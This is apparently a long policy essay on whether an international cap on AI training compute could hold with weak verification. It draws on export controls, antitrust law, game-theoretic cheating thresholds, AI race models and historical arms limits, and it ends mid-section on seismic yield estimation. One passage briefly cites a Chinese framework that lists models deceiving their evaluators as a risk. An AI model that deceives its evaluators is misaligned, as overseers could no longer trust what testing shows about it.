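American export controls show that a government's rules can influence what companies do, but also that companies may evade them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, was accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were.

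But by May, Commerce had also approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Lau and colleagues also cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. Whatever happened in that case, a government that wants its chipmaker to sell more chips will find it harder to police the buyers.

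Suppliers also can't block a training run by a developer that already owns enough chips. Google designs its own chips and runs its own cloud, so it wouldn't need an outside supplier's approval for a run at its Omaha site.

Investors could push a company to obey the limits or to break them. A listed company that hid an illegal run would also be hiding a large legal risk from its shareholders, which is an offence in many countries. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially to go public in the summer of 2026, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. But shareholders also want growth. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that companies whose funding depends on growth have reason to release products faster, while those short of money for computing may postpone or shrink their training runs.

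Insurers might refuse to cover a developer that could not show a licence, and few policies pay for losses from deliberate crimes. But insurers would have little history to use in pricing the risk, and the largest companies could do without insurance.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, would rely on product liability instead of an approval process, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. From December 9, according to the same article, the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove the maker was careless. Liability gives a company a reason to make its products safer but little reason to respect a limit on training, because a run that exceeds the limit but injures nobody creates no claim.

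A company can control its paperwork more easily than its employees. Dozens of people may have to help plan a large run, and someone has to sign a false declaration to hide it. Some would refuse if the law threatened them with prison as well as fining the company. California also protects employees who report serious dangers. Employees are less likely to refuse or report a run if they believe that their company is helping the country win a race, or if their own government has asked for the run.

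### How China would bind its developers

China already regulates its developers, but mostly by setting rules for the services they offer the public. Zhao explains that its binding rules on generative AI apply when a company provides a service to people in mainland China. Some companies must pass security assessments and register before launch. Regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms, so the rules also cover how a company built its model.

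China's existing rules don't give an outside evaluator ongoing access to a company while it trains a model. A Chinese standards body has published a framework that asks developers to check safety during training, including for risks such as models that deceive evaluators, but it is only guidance. Zhao also points out that letting people download a model may not clearly count as providing a service. A company that trained a model and never offered it to the public would be even less likely to fall under the existing rules. Nothing he describes depends on the size of a training run.

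No American law requires AI developers to give independent evaluators employee-like access to training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such access, and his company has committed to providing it.

The Chinese government could probably restrain a company faster than the US government could. In November 2020, two days before shares in the financial company Ant Group were due to start trading, Chinese regulators stopped the listing. An American developer facing a similar order could go to court and perhaps delay it for months.

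But the slower American system would leave more evidence. A bill, a licensing rule or a lawsuit would show China that the United States was applying the cap to its companies. If Beijing quietly told a Chinese developer to comply, the United States might see no sign of it, even if the developer obeyed completely. With weak verification, the country that binds its companies more effectively may therefore get less credit for it.

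### When companies want a limit but cannot agree on one

Some developers say they would slow down if their competitors did. In July 2026, leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Anthropic had written that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

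In the United States, an agreement among AI developers to limit training may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including bare agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead thinks a joint pause risks falling into this category. A joint compute cap carries the same risk, because *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of Amodei's plan by the law firm Holland & Knight, includes limits on training compute among the kinds of coordination that raise antitrust concerns.

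Safety might not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978, a society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding for engineering work would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument. Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on outsiders. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the proven loss.

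Companies could lower the legal risk by making the agreement weaker. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low, but there is little to make the others keep their word. A formal agreement is much riskier. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with a shared auditor. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The verification and penalties that would make a pause credible would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

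Four consumers filed a class action on September 18 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Their complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs stress that Congress has enacted no antitrust exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down. The lawsuit does not prove that there was an agreement, but it shows why companies might hesitate to make one.

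The government has been reluctant to grant AI companies an antitrust exemption. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for one that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and senators had also sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The head of the Federal Trade Commission suspects that the companies want to keep out competitors. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance.

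Antitrust guidance would help with some kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 government statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyberattacks, but doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development. Companies can also request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but that reassurance may not last. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) describes how the department withdrew a 1987 letter in August 2026, a month after relaunching the programme. Such letters also can't prevent private lawsuits.

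Some specialists think the antitrust danger is exaggerated. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe favour competition and increase output. But Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required. The carmakers were free to cooperate on the technology, but not to agree among themselves how good their products would be. A private cap on training could look like a similar agreement.

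A law would largely remove this antitrust problem. Felstead argues that companies obeying a binding statute are plainly not conspiring with each other. Informal government approval would not be enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. A joint statement by Trump and Xi, without legislation, would therefore be a poor defence for American developers that agreed with each other to cut their training runs.

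If Congress wrote an international cap into law, the cap could change what American developers do even if no one could verify China's compliance. Many of an American developer's closest competitors are also American, and one regulator could hold them all to the same limit. A company that had wanted to slow down but feared its domestic rivals could then do so. Congress could pass the same law without an agreement with China, so the treaty itself might add little, but it might help the law get enough votes to pass. The law would do much less to reassure companies whose main fear was a Chinese developer.

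### When the state wants the run

A government can enforce the limits strictly on its companies and still want to train a forbidden model itself. It may fear that a private developer will lose control of a system or become too powerful, but trust its own military to be careful. It may also suspect that its rival has a secret project, which weak verification could not rule out. Stopping private runs would also free chips and engineers for the state's own runs.

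The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A compute cap could explicitly cover government projects on paper, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. But prosecutors and regulators work for the government, and few could stop a secret project that its leaders had approved. An exempt project could also begin openly. Belfield suggests moving frontier training into a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, with strong security. Such a project could obey a cap, but it would also put the people and chips needed to break one under government control.

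When a company's own state restrains it, the cap works much like any other serious law. The company cancels or shrinks the training run because it fears the regulator, and it will probably do so whether or not another country is monitoring compliance.

A company whose government encourages it to cheat may hold the same licence and file the same reports as an honest one, but it no longer fears the law because officials accept false figures or tell inspectors to look elsewhere. Foreign law might still deter it. The EU requires developers to document how much computation they used to train the models they sell there, and its officials can ask for the figures. A developer that wanted European customers would have to lie to EU officials, who had no part in the arrangement, but one that worked only for its own state could ignore the EU's rules.

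A state project outside the law may file no licence application and publish no accounts. Fines and investors have no effect on it, and its staff may face prison for speaking about it rather than for taking part. Only the reasons the state's leaders have for keeping the promise would restrain it, including what they think their rival might discover and do in return.

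## When does it pay to keep a limit that is hard to check?

A government that could secretly break a compute cap has to weigh what it would gain from a forbidden training run against what its rival might do if the rival found out. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how likely discovery has to be for keeping the cap to be the better choice. That threshold depends heavily on what the government thinks it would gain by cheating. The payoffs in these examples are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

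### How likely discovery has to be

Suppose two states have agreed to cap training runs, and each year each state either keeps the cap or secretly breaks it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff R. If only one breaks it, that state gets T, which is more than R because it pulls ahead, and the other state does worst of all. If both break it, each gets P, which is less than R. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year a state does better by breaking the cap, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither broke it than if both did.

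Restraint can still benefit a state if the game goes on long enough. Let q be the chance that the rival detects cheating in a given year. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year compared with this one, so that at δ = 0.9 a payoff next year counts for 90% of the same payoff now. Assume both sides race permanently after a detection.

A state that cheats for a year gains T − R. With probability q it then loses R − P in every later year, and with the discounting those losses add up to δ(R − P) / (1 − δ). Restraint pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

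q × δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) ≥ T − R

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)]

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the required yearly chance of detection is (0.1 × 2) / (0.9 × 2), or about 11%. Even with monitoring this poor, under which a state that cheated every year would go undetected for nine years on average, cheating would not be worthwhile.

The required chance of detection is sensitive to δ, which reflects more than patience. δ is also lower for a government that expects the agreement to collapse soon, or expects to lose office, because it has less to lose by cheating. At δ = 0.7 the required chance is 43%, and at δ = 0.5 it is 100%. A bigger temptation to cheat, T, also raises it. If T were 10 instead of 5, with δ back at 0.9, the required chance would be 39%.

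Weak verification also produces false alarms, because a state that relies on satellites and leaks may mistake ordinary computing for a forbidden run. If an honest state had a 5% chance of looking guilty each year, the agreement would last only 20 years on average even if nobody cheated, so a state would have less to lose by cheating. To deter cheating with the original payoffs, the chance of an alarm when a state cheats would then have to be about 21%.

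The two sides might prefer to forgive an occasional alarm, but doing so reduces the penalty for cheating. If they raced for five years after a detection and then returned to the cap, the required chance of detection would be 27% instead of 11%, even without any false alarms.

### When a few hidden months could decide the race

We have assumed so far that the honest state can respond to cheating by joining the race and catching up. It can't if the cheat gains a lead that nobody can close, so breakout time, the time a cheat needs to gain such a lead, matters as much as detection.

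Suppose a state wins a decisive prize if it cheats for four periods without detection. The prize is worth 100 to it, lasting restraint is worth 30, and being caught is worth 10. These are totals, leaving out discounting and whatever the state earns along the way. The chance of escaping detection four times in a row is (1 − q)^4, so restraint pays if:

30 ≥ 100 × (1 − q)^4 + 10 × [1 − (1 − q)^4]

(1 − q)^4 ≤ 2/9

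q ≥ about 31%

The cheating side must face at least a 78% chance of being caught before it finishes. Breakout time determines how many opportunities its rival has to catch it.

| Breakout time (periods) | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 12 | 12% |

A longer breakout time therefore lets a rival deter more cheating without better intelligence. If finishing the 145-day run on 100,000 H100s from the earlier example were enough to win the prize, a rival with one opportunity a month to notice the run would need about a 26% chance of noticing each time to deter it. With 200,000 H100s, roughly what Google's Omaha site holds, the run would take half as long and the rival would need about a 45% chance. Limits on hardware speed, such as those of Miotti and Aguirre, would lengthen the run and lower the chance needed.

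The rival also needs time to act on what it learns. If responding takes one period, a discovery in the last period comes too late. A four-period breakout then leaves three periods in which detection is useful, so the required chance of detection per period rises from 31% to 39%.

A larger prize raises the required chance of detection further. If winning were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the rival would need a 62% chance of detecting cheating in each of the four periods. This is a problem for weakly checked limits, because the people most worried about advanced AI often expect the winner to gain enormous power.

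Daley similarly thinks the United States and China could both want early warning of each other's training runs if neither was sure that a temporary lead would last. If a large enough lead were decisive, the state that was behind would still welcome monitoring, but the state ahead would have no reason to take part. He adds that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there isn't one.

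### When racing is bad even for the winner

All of this assumes that a state wants to win the race. A state could prefer that nobody race if the system might escape its makers' control or the race might start a war.

Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A state that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to cheat, since 3 is more than 2. It races only out of fear that the other will. If p is the probability it gives to the rival's restraint, holding back is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so it holds back if:

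3p ≥ p + 1

p ≥ 1/2

This calculation depends on what each side believes about the other, not on detection. An agreement can change those beliefs without any inspection.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will hold back. At those odds, it expects a payoff of 1.2 from holding back and 1.4 from racing, so it races. Then both states sign a cap and pass laws enforcing it on their own companies. The government thinks a rival willing to hold back would do this 90% of the time, while one planning to race would do it only half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the rival will hold back rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.30), or about 55%, which makes holding back the better choice.

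The argument depends on the gap between 90% and 50%. If a state that planned to race would sign just as readily as one that didn't, its signature would be no evidence that it will hold back. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that this is a danger in such games, because even a player who intends to race wants the other side to hold back and would promise restraint to bring that about. A convincing agreement therefore has to require steps that a state planning to cheat would be reluctant to take, such as cancelling a developer's announced data centre or giving its own courts power over a training run.

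Domestic law can also lower the amount of trust required. If a government that raced alone lost half a point for breaking its own law, the threshold would fall from 50% to 40%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be this kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. They adopt two assumptions from those who want the United States to race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with their own survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a terrible choice. A rival that expected to lose everything might attack the data centres before the project finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people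 in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their payoff table is confusingly ordered, but this reading fits their text.) Under these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They also think the parties would need little enforcement, since fear of a race would be their main reason to comply. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, likewise argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

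Another example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control. They accept that a state concerned only with survival would go ahead. The United States would then have to be 90% sure of Chinese restraint before holding back, rather than 11%.

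They would reply that this example leaves out war and the danger to American democracy, and that both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand. This reply is reasonable, but it shows how much their optimism depends on the payoffs. If a government thinks its engineers can probably control the system, and that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, it needs almost complete trust that the rival is complying, which weak verification is unlikely to provide.

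### What makes a rival reckless

Other researchers have modelled AI races that are already under way, in which players choose how much safety to give up for speed. These models don't include a treaty, but they help show when the temptation to break a limit would be strongest.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that it avoids a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, while a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

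If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ / (en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each chooses 0.5, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If enmity falls by half, they choose full safety and the risk disappears. Adding teams can increase the risk. At e = 1 and μ = 2, two teams would run no risk, while five would run a 60% risk.

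Armstrong and colleagues also find, to their surprise, that more information can increase the risk. A team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. For two teams that are bitter enemies, with μ = 2, their formulas give no risk if teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if everyone knows everything.

This does not by itself justify weak verification, because the information in the model is about how capable a rival is, not whether it is keeping a promise. An inspector inside a data centre could learn both. A visit that showed the two countries were almost level could build trust in the agreement while making a breakout more tempting.

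*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the best performer always wins. It models a race between two states in which decisiveness, m, measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. If two states are equal and one drops a tenth of its precautions, that state would win about 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20.

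They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve the chance of winning. They also find that the harm from information depends on decisiveness. In their example with two very hostile states, knowing each other's capability makes the race safer when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while those who learn they are close compete harder. The second effect outweighs the first only if a small lead is likely to win.

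Secrecy can also make a state race against an opponent much weaker than it believes. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the US Air Force estimated in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, partly because Nikita Khrushchev boasted about them. By the time American intelligence corrected the mistake in 1961, the United States had built 40 and the Soviet Union 4. Under a weakly checked compute cap, rumours of a secret Chinese or American project could set off a similar race even if both governments were honest.

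*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models which competitor is more likely to take the risk when a leader and a laggard can each deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it risks deploying early to try to take the lead, and catching up would reduce the shared risk. In the model, making a technology safer can also backfire, because states may then deploy versions they had considered too dangerous.

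The worst partner for a compute cap would therefore be a hostile state that is behind but close enough to win with one forbidden training run. Strict export controls might reduce this problem by leaving that state no realistic chance of winning, while leaky ones might worsen it by leaving the state resentful and still able to win.

A leader could also reward the laggard for staying out. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing under some conditions. In the detection condition, sharing raises R, the value of restraint, so a lower chance of detection is enough. But the leader still has to learn of a breach before it can stop sharing.

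### A danger that nobody can locate

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on whether people keep promises that nobody can enforce when breaking them could bring disaster on everyone. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran one with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, without telling them that it was about climate change.

The students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to twenty chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, knowing that neither was binding. They then bought their chips without seeing what the others were buying.

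When the students knew that the danger line was 150, eight out of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one person had bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the line was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. In both versions, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

The result was very different when the line could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Groups bought 77 chips on average, and 82% of students bought fewer than they had pledged. Only one group out of ten had any chance of avoiding the loss, and that chance was 7%. The results changed little when the size of the loss was also uncertain.

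The payoffs explain the collapse. When the line is known and the others have bought their share, a student who skips the last chip saves €1 but makes everyone, including himself, lose €15. When the line could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student. With the €0.05 payment, he gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

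Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how wide the range of possible tipping points could be before cooperation failed, using 100 students for each of five ranges. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than about 16 chips.

| Danger line | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledge |
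|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for the known line and the widest range match the 2012 figures so closely that they probably come from the same groups, not from a repeat of the experiment.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a newer experiment with slightly less clear-cut results. In it, 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds, so they could see and react to each other's contributions. Halfway through, some groups learned that the danger line lay within a narrower range than they had thought. Learning that it was within 10% of a particular value improved cooperation, though not reliably, and learning that it was within 30% didn't help.

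The danger line looks much harder to locate for AI than in any of these cases, since even the proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. A treaty can replace that unknown line with a precise legal one, but crossing the legal line doesn't cause the disaster, so fear of the disaster can't enforce the cap by itself. The parties need some other penalty, which again raises the problem of detecting violations.

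Students in the experiment who held back saved a few euros but gained no power over the others. A state that broke a compute cap might gain such power, which could make cooperation harder than it was in the laboratory. But cooperation can survive more uncertainty about where the danger begins when the potential loss is larger. By the formula Barrett and Dannenberg use, a loss of about €95 instead of €15 would have made cooperation possible even if the line could fall anywhere between 100 and 200. Leaders who truly feared extinction might therefore tolerate a great deal of uncertainty about the line.

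### Which facts about AI matter most

Whether a lead in AI would be decisive is still disputed. Katzke and Futerman explain that a decisive lead would require a sudden leap in military power, large enough to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. If capabilities improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene before the lead became decisive. Cheating on a cap would then bring only a modest, temporary gain, and the requirement would be closer to the 11% of the repeated game.

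How quickly a lead becomes decisive is a separate factor. If it took years, even a poor intelligence service would have many chances to notice. But if a developer could use one forbidden model to design the next within weeks, the rival might have only one chance.

The temptation to break a limit may also grow as the technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing major results on nuclear fission around 1940, when estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily on the race. A weakly checked cap will be harder to keep as AI developers get better at predicting what one more large run would achieve.

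Whether leaders keep the cap also depends on how dangerous they believe the race is. Suppose that in the four-period race for a prize worth 100, the winner might lose control of its system, an outcome worth 0. If leaders put the chance of that at 10%, the required probability of detection falls only from 31% to 29% per period. At 50%, it falls to 16%. At 70%, they would keep the cap even with no chance of being caught.

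These numbers change greatly if leaders consider a disaster far worse than defeat. If they value disaster at −1,000, a disaster risk of just over 6% is enough to make them hold back, even without verification. Two presidents who agree on the odds could therefore make opposite choices because they differ on how bad a disaster would be.

Each side must also believe that the other shares its fear. Lasting restraint was worth 30 in this example because the rival was restraining itself too. If suspicion reduced that value to 15, the required chance of detection would rise from 31% to 51% per period. A president who fears losing control of AI may still approve a forbidden run if he thinks his rival doesn't share that fear.

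## Did states keep arms limits that nobody could inspect?

During the twentieth century, the major powers agreed to limit battleships, nuclear tests and biological weapons without allowing inspections. They mostly kept the limits on battleships and nuclear tests while those agreements lasted, but the Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons on an enormous scale.

### Battleships and cruisers

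By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and capped each country's total battleship tonnage at 525,000 for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, the five powers agreed not to start building new battleships for ten years.

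Governments had to report the size and building dates of each replacement ship, but no foreigner could come aboard to check. Rivals relied instead on naval attachés, newspapers and spies. They had plenty of time to notice a new battleship, which took about three years to build in a yard that thousands of workers entered every day.

The parties kept the limits on numbers until the mid-1930s, sometimes at great expense. In 1924 the US Navy sank the battleship Washington as a target when it was three-quarters complete. The London treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in building to the end of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. Britain laid down two battleships on January 1, 1937, the first day it was free to do so.

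Governments cheated more on weight. The treaty defined a ship's displacement as its weight when fully manned and armed for war, but without fuel or spare boiler water. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, points out that no ship was ever in that condition, so a foreign navy could not easily check the figure. Italy declared two battleships at 35,000 tons and built them at more than 40,000. Cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons each, were often overweight too. Japan declared its Mogami class at 8,500 tons, but the ships displaced about 11,000 after it strengthened their hulls. Naval Gazing calls the class probably the worst breach of the tonnage limit. Some American cruisers came out almost 1,000 tons under the limit because their designers were so careful to obey it.

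Navies also shifted to building ships that the treaty restricted less. It let the United States and Japan turn some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, and two of the Japanese conversions later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, and navies competed to build them up to the 10,000-ton limit. The London treaty also limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*.

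Some of this restraint would have happened anyway. Voters were tired of paying for weapons, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic saw political benefits in a deal, according to a U.S. Navy history. Japan had its own reason to accept a smaller fleet, because its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that the Americans would have to reduce theirs in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Still, Congress would probably not have scrapped a three-quarters-finished battleship if Japan and Britain had kept building. Britain's haste in January 1937 also suggests that the limits had been holding it back.

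States abandoned the treaty mostly openly. Japan gave two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934. In December 1936, less than three weeks before the limits expired, France laid down a battleship that exceeded its allowance and dismissed Britain's complaints. In 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and hid it so well that American intelligence underestimated its size and guns for most of the Second World War. Japan might therefore have been able to conceal an oversized battleship while the treaty was in force, but it withdrew before starting the Yamato.

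Outsiders also could not measure exactly how much computation counted toward a cap, since a developer might leave out failed runs or the computation it used to generate training data. Small overruns would matter little, because a run 10% or 20% over the cap would probably produce only a slightly better model, just as exceeding the weight limit made a cruiser only slightly better.

The comparison with battleships fails in two ways. A navy that missed a forbidden ship in its first year could still find it in its fifth, whereas a training run may last a few months and leave only a computer file. The naval treaty also capped each fleet's total, while a cap on run size would let a developer do any number of runs just below the limit.

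### A pause with no treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off more than 100 nuclear explosions in 1958 and none in 1959. Each had announced that it would stop testing while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they had signed no agreement.

Each side relied on its own instruments, which could easily detect an explosion in the atmosphere but might miss a small one underground. The same weakness led to the argument over inspections in 1963. In September 1961 the CIA (1961) was still considering whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly during the pause. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in 1996 includes none from that period.

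American scientists, meanwhile, explored how much they could do without quite breaking the promise. At Los Alamos they ran experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. On August 7, 1961, President Kennedy approved "lifting laboratory experiments to one ton", according to the State Department's *August 1961*, a list of official documents. The next day, his national security adviser requested a standby plan for resuming tests.

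The Soviet Union was much further ahead with its preparations. According to the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, American analysts thought it had probably decided in late July to resume testing, after preparing its test sites for many months in case they were needed. They thought military pressure to test had been building for some time, and that Western firmness over Berlin almost certainly contributed to the decision.

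The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* includes the account of one official, Dr Scoville, who thought that the logistical work went back to the spring and that Soviet scientists had worked vigorously on new designs since 1958.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* puts the series at about 50 explosions. One of them, at roughly 50 megatons, remains the largest nuclear test ever. The United States restarted underground tests within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing in earnest until April 1962. From June 1960 to early 1961, its Nevada test site had received money only for research into detecting other countries' underground explosions, not for staying ready to test weapons.

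The pause clearly changed what governments did. All three had just finished large series of tests and had results to study, so they would probably have tested less in 1959 anyway. But it is hard to believe that two rivals developing new missiles would otherwise have tested nothing for almost three years. France, which had not promised to pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, worried most that even a treaty banning tests would not stop the Soviet Union from preparing another series. In October 1961 he opposed returning to an "uncontrolled moratorium", as the State Department's *October 1961* calls it. According to Time, Kennedy said the United States would demand inspections for test preparations as well as monitors to detect tests.

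The same problem would arise under a compute cap. A developer could obey it for years while buying chips, connecting data centres and testing new methods in small runs. When the government abandoned the cap, the developer could start a very large run almost at once. The problem would be worse in one respect, because a site kept ready for nuclear tests earns nothing, while a developer can make money by using its chips to answer customers' questions.

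The end of the nuclear pause was also obvious. American instruments detected the first Soviet explosion the same day, so the United States could respond. The first training run above a compute cap would produce no such signal, so a government that honoured the cap might keep doing so for months after its rival had stopped.

### A cap of 150 kilotons

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The National Security Archive argues that this helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

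The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest parallel to a compute cap, because both limit a quantity that outsiders can only estimate. Politicians chose the treaty's limit, and a Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974 76* (2007) that his delegation left it to the two leaders. In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine report that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow, but the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. They think the limit was set at 150 mainly because that would interfere least with the American weapons programme.

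The limit did not take effect until 1976, and its first result was to bring large explosions forward. Until then, both countries were free to test larger bombs. Van der Vink and Paine report that the United States used the delay to test new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit. The head of one American weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied the data for the next generation of missiles, and that he assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

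### Measuring an explosion from abroad

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that stations around the world can record. Any explosion near 150 kilotons is easy to detect, but its size is harder to estimate. Analysts measure how far the ground moves, correct for distance and average the results from many stations to get a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield using past explosions of known size.

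For the main Soviet test site, at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, derived this relation between magnitude m and yield Y in kilotons:

m = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀ Y

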